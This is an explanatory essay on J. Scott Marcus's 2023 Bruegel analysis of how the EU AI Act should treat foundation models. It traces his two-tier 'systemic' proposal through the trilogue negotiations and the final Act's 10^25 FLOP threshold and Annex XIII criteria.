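# J. Scott Marcus's 2023 Bruegel analysis of the EU AI Act and generative AI

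## Why the draft AI Act did not fit foundation models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Between those dates OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to decide how a draft written with specialised AI tools in mind should treat the far more general models behind the chatbot. On 19 July 2023, the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel published a short analysis by J. Scott Marcus, *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*. Marcus argued that the draft fitted these general models badly, and that only the most important of them should bear the full set of duties.

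Marcus is an engineer and economist who has worked mostly on the regulation of communications networks. His Bruegel staff profile, *J. Scott Marcus*, lists posts as chief technology officer of Genuity, a large internet backbone company; Senior Advisor for Internet Technology at the US Federal Communications Commission (2001 to 2005); and a director of WIK-Consult, the consulting arm of the German research institute WIK (2005 to 2015). In 2023 he was a Senior Fellow at Bruegel. He later held posts at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), another think tank, and at the European University Institute, according to CEPS's *J. Scott Marcus* and the Centre for Digital Society's *Scott Marcus*.

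The analysis is a few pages long and contains no new data or cost estimates. Marcus argues from the draft law and a handful of cited works, so readers can assess only the reasoning and how accurately Marcus describes the legal texts.

A foundation model is trained on broad data, and others can adapt it to many tasks. Generative AI, which produces text, images, video or other content, runs on such models. Marcus defines foundation models as "models through which machines learn from data", which is too broad because it would also cover a spam filter. The European Parliament's narrower definition, quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, required a model to be trained on broad data "at scale", designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

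### Risk by intended purpose

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal distinguishes uses of AI that create an unacceptable risk, a high risk, and a low or minimal risk. The draft banned unacceptable uses, which included social scoring by public authorities and systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people. It allowed high-risk uses under certain conditions. These uses included AI safety components in products already subject to outside inspection, such as certain machines and medical devices, and stand-alone systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, for instance in employment and education. The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) had to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, allow for human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment, a check against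 the legal requirements, before selling it. The draft required disclosure of AI use in chatbots and deep fakes. Most other systems were subject only to voluntary codes of conduct. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal commentary on the negotiations, reports that the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5 to 15 percent of all AI applications.

The draft Act classified a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Commission took this idea from EU product-safety law, which requires the maker of a machine to say what it is for and show that it is safe for that use. Marcus mistakenly traces the structure to "product liability legislation", which determines who pays after an injury, whereas safety rules govern what a maker must do before a sale.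 The error does not undermine his argument, because the single, well-defined purpose he has in mind is a feature of the safety rules.

The draft used a system's intended purpose to set requirements as well as to classify systems. Article 9 required providers of high-risk systems to test that the system performed consistently for its intended purpose, using metrics suited to that purpose. Article 10 called for training data that reflected the geographical, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use. Without an intended purpose, it is not clear what a provider would test for.

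### The argument and its obvious reply

Marcus calls the draft AI Act "a poor fit" for foundation models because it assigns duties according to the intended use of an AI application. A foundation model has no single intended use, since customers can adapt it to many uses, each with its own risks. The draft therefore provides no way to determine which category a foundation model belongs to.

Suppose two companies build on the same language model. One sells an app that writes birthday poems, and the other sells a tool that ranks job applicants based on their applications. The draft works for both products. The poem app is minimal risk, and its maker has to do little more than tell users they are dealing with a machine. The ranking tool is an employment system under Annex III, so its maker must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems.

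The model is difficult to classify because it is the same in both products. If its developer describes it as a general text tool, it has no listed purpose and escapes the high-risk duties, even though it does the ranking in the hiring tool. If the law instead classifies it by its most dangerous possible use, nearly every capable language model is high-risk, and the developer must meet a hiring tool's obligations for a model that most people may use to write verse. Marcus's conclusion therefore holds, but only for the model. The draft could classify the finished applications, a distinction that the analysis does not state explicitly.

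The Commission's position in 2021 was roughly that the law could regulate the ranking tool and leave the model alone, because harm happens in use and the tool's maker knows the use. Its draft said only that suppliers of pre-trained models "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that used them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that the Commission expected those companies to obtain whatever information they needed, and had mostly narrow models in mind, trained for one task such as classifying images.

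With a foundation model, this leaves the downstream provider (the company that builds its own system on another company's model) with duties it may be unable to perform. Article 10 required training data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. The maker of the ranking tool did not choose the model's data and may never see them. If the model marks down applicants with foreign names, the toolmaker can detect this and adjust the output, but it cannot retrain the underlying model from scratch. A start-up would also struggle to get documentation from a supplier many times its size. Every other customer has to find the same flaw separately. This duplicates a lot of work, because one model may end up in "countless" downstream systems, as the Parliament put it in a passage quoted in Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*.

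The reply still has some force. No model developer can test for every job, language and hiring practice, so somebody who knows the setting has to do some of the testing. The example therefore supports dividing the duties between the model and the application, as the Parliament's text did. Barani, van Boven and Van Dyck point out in *Generative AI and the EU AI Act* that developing a foundation model did not by itself count as high-risk under that text, and that each system built on one still had to be classified in the usual way.

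### Nine harms

Marcus lists nine risks of generative AI:

1. sophisticated disinformation, such as deep fakes
2. deliberate exploitation of minorities and vulnerable groups
3. bias inherited from training data
4. encouragement of harmful acts, including self-harm
5. job losses
6. "hallucinations", false answers that sound convincing
7. heavy use of computing power and energy
8. misuse by criminals or terrorists
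9. use of copyrighted works in training without payment

Marcus writes that addressing these problems will require coming to terms with foundation models. This is truer of some problems than others. Bias, hallucination and the encouragement of self-harm arise largely from how a developer trains a model, and the developer can measure and reduce them before release, even if it can't remove them. The developer also decides how much energy to use in training and which copyrighted material to include, and no downstream company can reverse those decisions.

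Disinformation, exploitation and criminal misuse usually require a person with bad intentions. Requiring developers to act, for example by making models refuse harmful requests and by monitoring accounts, can make such misuse harder, but it offers less protection once anyone can download the model and remove the safeguards. The 2021 draft partly addressed disinformation and exploitation by requiring disclosure of deep fakes and banning systems that exploit vulnerable groups. Neither rule would have done much to stop someone from using an ordinary chatbot for the same purposes.

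A model that passes every test of accuracy and safety is likely to displace more workers than one that fails. Governments that want to soften that effect will have to use labour, tax or social policy, and nothing Marcus proposes in the analysis would address it.

### The positions in mid-2023

By July 2023 the draft was in trilogue, the negotiations in which the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the Commission agree the final text of an EU law. The Parliament and the Council had each already adopted a position that moved away from the 2021 text on the point Marcus criticises.

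The Council of the EU (2021) was the first to address general-purpose AI, adding an article to a compromise text to exclude such systems. A year later it reversed course. Its negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), is formally dated 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, but the member states' representatives had agreed the wording on 18 November. Under Article 4b, a general-purpose system that might serve as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have to meet the high-risk requirements. These would apply only once the Commission had adapted them in implementing acts (detailed secondary rules), due within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Providers would also have to give downstream companies the information they needed to comply.

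Article 4b addressed the lack of an intended purpose by redefining the term, for these systems, as their possible high-risk use. In the example above, the model would have come under the rules because someone could use it to rank job applicants. Under Article 4c, however, a provider was exempt from Article 4b if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, did so in good faith, and had no sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. That last condition is hard to meet for a widely available chatbot, though the provider would have been the first to judge whether it had met it.

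Marcus does not mention the Council's position. This omission is the largest gap in his account, because the Council, one of the two legislative chambers, had already tried to fix the mismatch within the old framework.

The Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions (SCL, *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, 2023). Its Article 28b placed duties directly on the developer of a foundation model, before release and regardless of how customers later used it. A later presidency note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), describes the two approaches as targeting different parts of the value chain but apparently addressing the same concerns. The difference matters a good deal for Marcus's analysis because only the Parliament's rules applied regardless of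 the model's intended purpose.

### Three duties and a verdict

Marcus singles out risk identification, testing and documentation from Article 28b. On risk identification, he concedes that a developer cannot foresee every use but says that it usually knows some sources of trouble. For example, OpenAI knew that GPT-4's training data had language biases, because over 60 percent of websites are in English. The example is well chosen because a model that is weak in Hungarian has that weakness whether it writes poems or ranks applicants.

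Marcus says that the Parliament would require developers to identify and mitigate such risks "with the support of independent experts". The Parliament's text mentions involving experts only as an example of an appropriate method. It also covers a broader range of risks, including those to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers would also have to document the risks they could not mitigate, a requirement that Marcus omits but Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) includes.

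The testing duty concerned appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability (how far people can understand why a model produces what it does), safety and cybersecurity. Marcus reports this accurately, except for omitting "corrigibility", roughly the ease of correcting a model. Marcus's reason for the duty is that a building block for many other systems should meet some minimum standard. The duty to provide documentation, with intelligible instructions, addresses the downstream provider's difficulty most directly, because it would give the maker of the ranking tool a legal claim to some information about the model it was building on.

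Marcus introduces these three as a selection. The full list in Barani and colleagues also includes data governance, reduced energy use, a quality management system and registration in an EU database. Generative models were subject to further requirements, including safeguards against illegal output and a public summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. Energy and copyright are both among Marcus's nine harms, so it is odd that he omits the Parliament's provisions on them.

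Marcus concludes that the new obligations would be "positive steps" but lack detail and clarity, would depend heavily on later standards, benchmarks and Commission guidelines, and might prove too burdensome. An "appropriate" level of interpretability, for instance, means very little until someone specifies how to measure it and how much is enough. EU product law often works this way, with general requirements in the statute and technical detail in standards, and the Commission had planned the same for high-risk AI systems. But developers of foundation models in 2023 had nothing comparable to the decades of standards that makers of toys and machinery can draw on.

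Whether the duties were too heavy is harder to say, because Marcus gives no figures. Fieldfisher, a law firm commenting on the May 2023 version, thought that models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately had the rules been in force, but a legal opinion cannot replace a cost estimate. The complaint that the duties were too heavy also conflicts somewhat with the complaint that they were unspecified, since an unspecified duty may cost very little. It becomes expensive when cautious firms do more than they need to, and small firms are less able to afford that. Article 28b gave OpenAI and a ten-person start-up the same obligations, which Marcus's two-tier proposal would change.

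## Marcus's case for systemic and non-systemic models

Marcus would keep the Parliament's three duties but impose them in full only on providers of "systemically important" foundation models. Providers of other foundation models would carry much lighter burdens. A systemic foundation model (SFM) is therefore one important enough to warrant the full set of obligations. Marcus gives no threshold or formal test for this, only some criteria that a regulator might use, so we have to work out what the term means from his reasons for the distinction and the law he takes as a precedent.

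### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online services. Marcus quotes its principle that obligations should be "adapted to the type, size and nature" of the service. In the text published by the Council of the EU, all intermediary services have some basic duties, and hosting services and online platforms have more. The heaviest duties fall on very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Providers of these very large services must assess their "systemic risks" every year, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or minors, and take steps to reduce them.

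The DSA puts a service in the top layer because of its reach. Small companies are exempt from many of the platform duties, but they lose the exemption if their platform becomes very large. A provider's resources matter only afterwards, because its measures against the risks must be proportionate to its economic capacity. Marcus, by contrast, would consider a company's resources when deciding whether its model is systemic.

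The line is also harder to draw for AI models. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* points out that legislators knew the platform market well enough to set the DSA's parameters fairly easily, whereas the main AI developers and their effect on the market were still new. Marcus borrows the DSA's structure but has no equivalent of its threshold of 45 million users.

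### Affordability and damage

Marcus's first reason for two tiers is that SFMs will mostly come from bigger companies, which can more easily afford demanding compliance work. This is plausible because much of the cost is fixed. If a full programme of tests and audits cost €2 million (an invented figure, since Marcus gives none), it would use 0.02 percent of a €10 billion budget but 40 percent of a €5 million one.

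The evidence on disclosure is less favourable to this argument. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, graded ten providers on 12 of the 22 requirements they found in the Parliament's text. Only Hugging Face/BigScience, which had released its model openly, scored at least 75 percent, while Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha scored below 25 percent. The researchers thought that much of the missing work was minimal compared with building a model, so a firm that can afford to train one can probably afford to describe it. However, they graded only what they could check from public information, which left out some of the most substantive requirements. Extensive testing may still be beyond a small firm.

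The second reason is that a failure by a small firm with few customers tends to do far less damage than a failure of an SFM. Suppose a popular model makes a harmful error for 2 percent of the 10 million people it affects, and an obscure one for 10 percent of 10,000 people. The popular model harms 200,000 people and the obscure one 1,000, even though the obscure model's error rate is five times as high. A regulator with few experts should start with the popular model. This assumes that the errors are about equally serious and that a developer with few customers affects few people. The second assumption fails if the developer's only customer is a national recruitment agency, because the agency uses the model on many people.

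A developer's ability to pay for testing can also be out of proportion to the damage its model could do. Google could easily afford to test a minor model that hardly anyone uses, while a start-up's model might spread to thousands of companies before the start-up earned enough to pay for an audit. Marcus does not say whether ability to pay or potential damage should matter more. The DSA gives priority to reach, and that seems right here too, because a developer's lack of money does not protect the people its model harms.

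### Would equal duties entrench the leaders?

Marcus also argues that imposing every obligation on every provider would strengthen the dominance of companies with a considerable lead, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He adds that other firms might find it very hard to catch up even without new rules.

Marcus refers readers to a more optimistic Bruegel publication on competition, Carugati's (2023) *Competition in generative artificial intelligence foundation models*, which found that developers faced "low or surmountable entry barriers". For example, researchers made the chatbot Koala by adapting Meta's LLaMA model for less than $100. Carugati expected problems later, for instance if dominant firms refused access to their models or data. Carugati's findings weaken Marcus's claim that rivals could hardly catch up anyway, but not his claim about regulation, because almost any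 audit would be the largest expense for a developer that spends $100 on training.

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers some evidence on whether uniform rules favour large firms. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent for EU residents. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, because websites were more likely to keep the biggest ones. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, but an effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinised most.

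The danger Marcus describes is therefore real, though it may be temporary. The GDPR study also suggests that his remedy of lighter duties for small developers could save them money but lose them some customers. Concentration rose because customers kept the big suppliers, and a company building a hiring tool might likewise prefer a fully audited model to one with lighter checks.

The OECD reported in 2026 that developers of foundation models had repeatedly challenged the leader and that prices had fallen, although structural risks to competition remained. No single company seems to have a secure lead, but a few large ones could still share one.

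### The criteria and the list

Marcus's criteria for identifying SFMs fall into two groups:

- **Known before release:** the data sources, the computing power used for the initial training, the money invested, and openness to outside checking, for example through open source code or a review by vetted experts.
- **Known only afterwards:** the number of downloads, use in downstream services, and revenue.

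Marcus credits Bommasani and colleagues, and Kai Zenner's article *A law for foundation models*, which the OECD was about to publish, with "useful hints" on criteria. Zenner was close to the negotiations, and in *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness* he gives his job as head of office and digital policy adviser to Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament.

The word "hints" fairly describes what the Stanford work offers. Bommasani and colleagues sorted legal duties under the headings of data, computing power, the model itself and its deployment, but did not use these to rank models by importance. They did suggest, by analogy with the DSA's rules for very large platforms, that only the most influential providers should have to report how people use their models. Marcus used the same analogy a month later.

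A regulator needs criteria from the first group because it cannot wait for download figures before requiring safety tests. Marcus says that these early measures "presumably correlate somewhat" with a model's later importance and its provider's ability to pay. He is right to hedge, since a model's cost does not reliably predict how widely it will be used. Openness is harder to apply as a criterion, and Marcus doesn't say whether it should increase or reduce a provider's duties. Outsiders can inspect an open model more easily, which might justify lighter duties, but its developer has less control over how people use it.

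In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) reject downloads as a measure of reach because they do not show how many people use a model in a given period. Download counts also cannot measure the use of closed models. The researchers prefer user counts to staff numbers or revenue as a trigger for reporting, because a small provider may serve many users. They propose that companies that offer access to a model and serve many users report monthly user counts. These counts would include business customers that build the model into their own products, since one such customer may pass it on to thousands of people.

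Because the early measures are only estimates, Marcus wants a list of SFMs that can change as the market develops. The Commission could add a model that caught on unexpectedly and remove one that no longer qualified. The DSA works in a similar way, but the Commission ends a designation only after a full year below the threshold, which is a long time for a foundation model. The DSA also gives a newly designated provider four months before the extra duties apply. Marcus proposes no timetable for either step.

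### A small model in a hospital

Marcus would still require non-systemic providers to identify risks, test their models and document them, because even a small firm's model may end up in high-risk products. The testing and verification would be much less intensive, though "not less than reasonably stringent". Guidance, perhaps from the Commission, would supply the details.

Suppose a firm of twelve people licenses a language model to two customers. One makes a tool that ranks job applicants, and the other makes medical software that uses patients' notes to help a hospital decide whom to treat first. The model has few customers and cost little to train, so it would probably be non-systemic. But both products are high-risk, so their makers must meet the full requirements for high-risk systems whatever the model's status.

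Those requirements would catch many problems. The maker of the hiring tool can check for bias against foreign names, and the medical company can compare the software's advice with that of doctors.

Suppose the training data contained very little Hungarian medical text, and the model sometimes reads "no chest pain" as "chest pain" in Hungarian notes. The developer is best placed to know about the gap in the data. The medical company may not think to look for it, and may be unable to repair the model even if it finds the fault. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argues that flaws in foundation models will be "impossible to trace and mitigate" if the burden falls on downstream companies. A test in Hungarian would reveal the error, so that claim is too strong for this example, but the company would need to know to run such a test.

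Lighter testing could be acceptable here if the developer still had to provide full documentation. Marcus's wording allows for this, because he proposes reducing testing, analysis, review and verification but does not mention documentation. However, nothing in his scheme increases the developer's duties when it learns that a hospital will rely on its model. The lighter duties are not enough unless the developer must then test for weaknesses relevant to medical notes and share the results, even if the model stays off the SFM list. Bommasani and colleagues note that the draft law had further requirements for developers whose models became part of high-risk systems, which might have filled some of the gap.

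### Safe or unsafe, whatever the size

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, opposed any division by size. *AI Act*, a post published after the 2023 summer break on the association's policy site, the Disruptive Competition Project, argues that the Act is product-safety law and that a product is either safe to sell or it isn't. On this view, a model's cost and number of downloads are irrelevant.

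The best reply is that the law can hold two products to the same safety standard while requiring different amounts of proof. EU product law already requires all machines and medical devices to be safe, but only some to undergo outside inspection. Marcus's scheme likewise mostly varies the proof. Still, weaker proof requirements will let more unsafe models through, and the CCIA is right that a small model can do serious harm. Its claim that reputation keeps the leading companies careful is less convincing. Bommasani and colleagues found that major releases had become less transparent, and in its GPT-4 report OpenAI cited competition as well as safety as reasons for withholding training details.

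Bertin Martens, also of Bruegel, raises a related problem in *The European Union AI Act*, written in early 2024 about the agreed text of the law. He argues that models that are small in computing power, whoever makes them, can be as versatile as larger models but usually give less accurate answers without extra guidance, so they are not necessarily less risky. This barely weakens Marcus's argument about damage, because an inaccurate model with few users may still hurt fewer people overall. It is a bigger problem for his criteria. A cheap, inaccurate model used in thousands of hiring tools would look unimportant until somebody collected the usage figures, so the list would have to be updated quickly.

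The CCIA also thinks a dividing line would lead developers to aim for less capable models with fewer users, and Martens warns that costly rules for large models could confine small developers to a niche far from the technological frontier. Marcus does not discuss these concerns. His lighter tier would make it easier to enter the market but could make growth less attractive.

### Widely used or dangerous in itself

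Another objection is that the heaviest duties should fall on the most capable models. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, one malicious user would be enough to cause a disaster, even if the model had only 500 users or its developer could not afford more tests.

Röttger and colleagues distinguish risks that come from a model's capability from risks that come from its reach. A slight political or gender bias in a popular chatbot can influence millions of people through ordinary use, even if the model is far from the most advanced. Capability risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, depend more on misuse and could be catastrophic, but there is no consensus on how likely they are. The harms from reach are probably less severe but almost certainly happening already.

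"Systemic" can mean widely used, as with a bank whose failure would damage many others, or it can mean dangerous in itself. Marcus's reasons mostly support the first meaning. Customers, downloads, downstream use and revenue measure reach, and the ability to pay for compliance is unrelated to danger. Computing power and investment might indicate capability, but Marcus offers them as predictors of market importance and ability to pay. He comes closer to the second meaning in a later passage on audits, where he asks whether "increasingly capable" models pose a great systemic risk.

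There is a good case for heavier duties on widely used models even if they are not especially capable. If most employers used the same model to rank applicants, a person it marked down unfairly would have few other places to apply. Several flawed models would probably at least make different mistakes. The European Policy Centre's *AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech* argues that the dominant providers' central role calls for measures beyond the tiered duties then under discussion.

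A little-used model may still be unsafe, so a law that covers risks from both capabilities and reach needs two ways to classify a model as systemic. Under the final Act's *Recital 111*, reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, a model can qualify through high-impact capabilities or through a significant impact on the EU market due to its reach.

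## How the two-tier idea fared in the negotiations and the law

For a few weeks in autumn 2023, the negotiators had a proposal that treated capability and reach separately. In October, Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, suggested three tiers: all foundation models, very capable foundation models, and general-purpose AI systems used on a large scale in the EU. Marcus's SFMs resemble the third tier more than the second, although Spain's rules for the third tier covered the finished system and Marcus wanted to regulate the model.

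Google and the European AI Forum, an association of AI entrepreneurs, objected to the tiers. Other companies were divided. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) surveyed the positions and reports that the French developer Mistral AI complained loudly about the cost of compliance, and that model developers in the trade association DigitalEurope opposed a two-tier regime. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements on foundation models.

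The split makes sense because a firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model benefits from good documentation, and the firm that trained the model has to write it. The split also complicates Marcus's argument that uniform duties would hurt small firms, since many small AI firms buy models rather than train them. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, supported tiers because she, like Marcus, thought they would let competitors to the major AI companies emerge without onerous restrictions.

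In November, France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would have had to commit to codes of conduct and publish basic information about their models, with no penalties at first. This would have left no upper tier for Marcus's SFMs. The Parliament insisted on binding requirements, the Commission and Spain now favoured two tiers, and the talks stalled.

### Stanford's proposal to measure impact

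The Stanford centre that published Bommasani and colleagues' grading of model providers also proposed a compromise on 1 December 2023. Every commercial or well-resourced provider would have to disclose information about its models, and providers of "high-impact" models would face stricter requirements, including outside audits. The centre's researchers judged that most of the disclosures would cost developers very little, though their estimate left out legal staff. They described the plan as potential common ground between the negotiators rather than their ideal law.

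A model would enter the upper tier once it had a demonstrated impact on society. Stanford CRFM lists seven quantities that could stand in for impact:

- paying customers
- downstream applications
- downstream high-risk systems
- users of all those applications together
- users of the high-risk systems
- areas of high-risk use, such as employment, in which those systems operate
- queries sent to the model

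A provider can be expected to know directly only how many customers it has. To find some of the model's other users, the researchers suggested that every company registering a high-risk system in the EU's database should name the foundation model it is built on. They compared this to counting a scientific paper's citations, which others can do even though the paper's writers cannot track its readers.

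The proposal is close to Marcus's but uses better measures. For the small firm whose model ends up in a hiring tool and a hospital, downloads and revenue would look negligible. But the database would list two high-risk systems that use the model, so a regulator would at least know that a hospital relied on it.

The weakness of using impact is that even a new OpenAI model would start in the lower tier and take on the stricter duties only after millions of people had begun to use it. The Stanford researchers allowed for other measures, such as the computing power and investment on Marcus's list, only if nobody had found a satisfactory way to measure impact by the time the law took effect. They left the threshold to the AI Office, the Commission department that would supervise these providers, because too little was known about how widely people used each model.

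### The December agreement

The political agreement reached on 8 December 2023 had two tiers. All providers of general-purpose AI models, as the text now called them, had basic duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" had additional ones. Providers could use codes of practice to show compliance, which gave France, Germany and Italy part of what they wanted, but the duties themselves were binding.

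The agreement measured the upper tier in FLOP (floating-point operations), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. This idea came late, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces it to AI governance researchers, particularly a July 2023 paper that suggested treating any model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁶ FLOP as potentially dangerous. That paper appeared in the same month as Marcus's analysis but, unlike it, focused on what a model might be able to do.

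The negotiators considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP and chose 10²⁵. The top of that range is 100,000 times the bottom, which suggests nobody had a firm basis for any particular number. According to the commentary, the need for a quick deal and the year's debate about existential risk probably both played a part. A compute threshold also had a practical advantage over user counts, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts.

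### How a model enters the upper tier

Article 51 of the final Act, reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, sets out two ways to classify a model as having systemic risk. The first is that the model has "high impact capabilities", assessed with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities when its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The second is that the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

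The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the technology improves, but the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations stays fixed until the Commission changes it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A model that exceeded the threshold in 2023 may therefore still be presumed to have systemic risk when it is far less capable than the most advanced models.

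A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to *Article 52* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act. For a large model, this could be well before training ends. In a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training (the initial, usually largest, stage of training). They also ask for clearer guidance on when a developer can be reasonably certain that it will cross the threshold.

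The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. Under the DSA, by contrast, a platform has to challenge its designation in court. If the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the provider can request a reassessment after six months, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

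Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. This is close to the adjustable list that Marcus proposed, but he apparently meant his list to determine which models were systemic. Under the Act, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the upper tier even if the Commission has not yet listed it.

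### Marcus's criteria and Annex XIII

When the Commission designates a model by decision, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the computation used for training, the types of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users.

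| Marcus's criterion | Closest provision in the Act | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Quality or size of the training data | Partial, since the source of the data is not a criterion |
| Computing power for initial training | Total training computation, both in Annex XIII and in the 10²⁵ presumption | Close |
| Money invested | Estimated cost of training, as an indication of computation | Partial |
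| Openness to outside checking | None | None |
| Downloads | Number of registered end users | Loose |
| Use in downstream services | Number of registered business users in the EU | Close |
| Revenue | None | None |

Four of the seven criteria have at least a partial counterpart in the law, and a fifth has a loose one, but the counterparts serve different purposes. Money is relevant in Annex XIII only as an indication of how much computation a developer used. Marcus also treated it as a sign of ability to pay, which the Annex does not cover. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold has the same additional duties as Google.

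The criteria that Marcus does not include mostly concern capability. Annex XIII directs the Commission to consider how many tasks a model can perform without further training, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. A model that can handle biological sequences may deserve attention for that reason, even if it generates no revenue.

Reach also counts in the Act, but less than computation. The Annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP puts a model in the upper tier unless its provider can show otherwise, whereas reaching 10,000 business users meets only one of the criteria that the Commission weighs together in what a recital, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls an "overall assessment".

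Marcus would probably call a fairly weak model systemic if it had 20,000 business customers, most of which used it to sort job applications. The Commission could try to designate it because of its impact, but the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The provider could object that biased ranking is already a familiar problem in much less capable models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also questions whether the definition excludes known risks of smaller models even when those risks become systemic. The Act allows designation based on reach, but the legal basis is weaker than the threshold of 10,000 business users suggests.

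The law's upper tier mainly covers models whose capabilities make them dangerous, while Marcus's mainly covers those that matter because of their size and place in the market. In early 2024 the two approaches would still have selected many of the same companies. Martens, writing for Bruegel, put the cost of developing a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, often more than start-ups could afford. The most capable models came from companies with a lot of money or a rich partner, and these also tended to have the most customers. The two approaches would differ on models that are widely used but not especially powerful, or the reverse.

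### GPT-4 and Llama 2

Martens cites estimates of 2×10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 8×10²³ for Meta's Llama 2, both from 2023. These estimates put GPT-4 at twice the threshold and Llama 2 at 8 percent of it.

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training a language model at about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens:

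6 × (7×10¹⁰) × (2×10¹²) ≈ 8.4×10²³ FLOP

This agrees with the estimate. To reach 10²⁵, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 24 trillion tokens, roughly twelve times as many as it used. The estimate for GPT-4 is less certain because OpenAI has not published the corresponding figures.

Martens also writes that currently available models do not reach the threshold, which contradicts the figure for GPT-4 in the same article. If that estimate is even roughly right, at least one widely used model was already above the threshold when the EU adopted the Act.

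Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, the day before Marcus's analysis came out, and let most companies download it and build on it. Its downloads and downstream use could well have qualified it as an SFM under his proposal, and Meta could certainly have afforded the compliance work. However, the model is far below the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so the Commission would have to make a case for designating it.

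### Compute as a criterion in late 2026

Training computation is a resource used to build a model, and its link to capability weakens as developers learn to get more from each operation. If, for illustration, better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.25×10²⁴ in 2026, well under the threshold. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* predicted at the end of 2023 that the threshold would become a weaker guide to capability in this way, because smaller models trained on more and better data were already outperforming larger ones.

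Developers seldom publish the figures needed to test this prediction, but Anthropic has now released some. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that outside estimates had generally been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the totals include the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. They are therefore comparable with the Act's measure, which counts all computation intended to improve a model before its release. Marcus's phrase, the computing resources required "to initially train the model", might have excluded the later stages.

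According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, McCandlish said that computation is a poorer guide to progress at the frontier than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could therefore miss capable models. Anthropic accepted that figure as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation.

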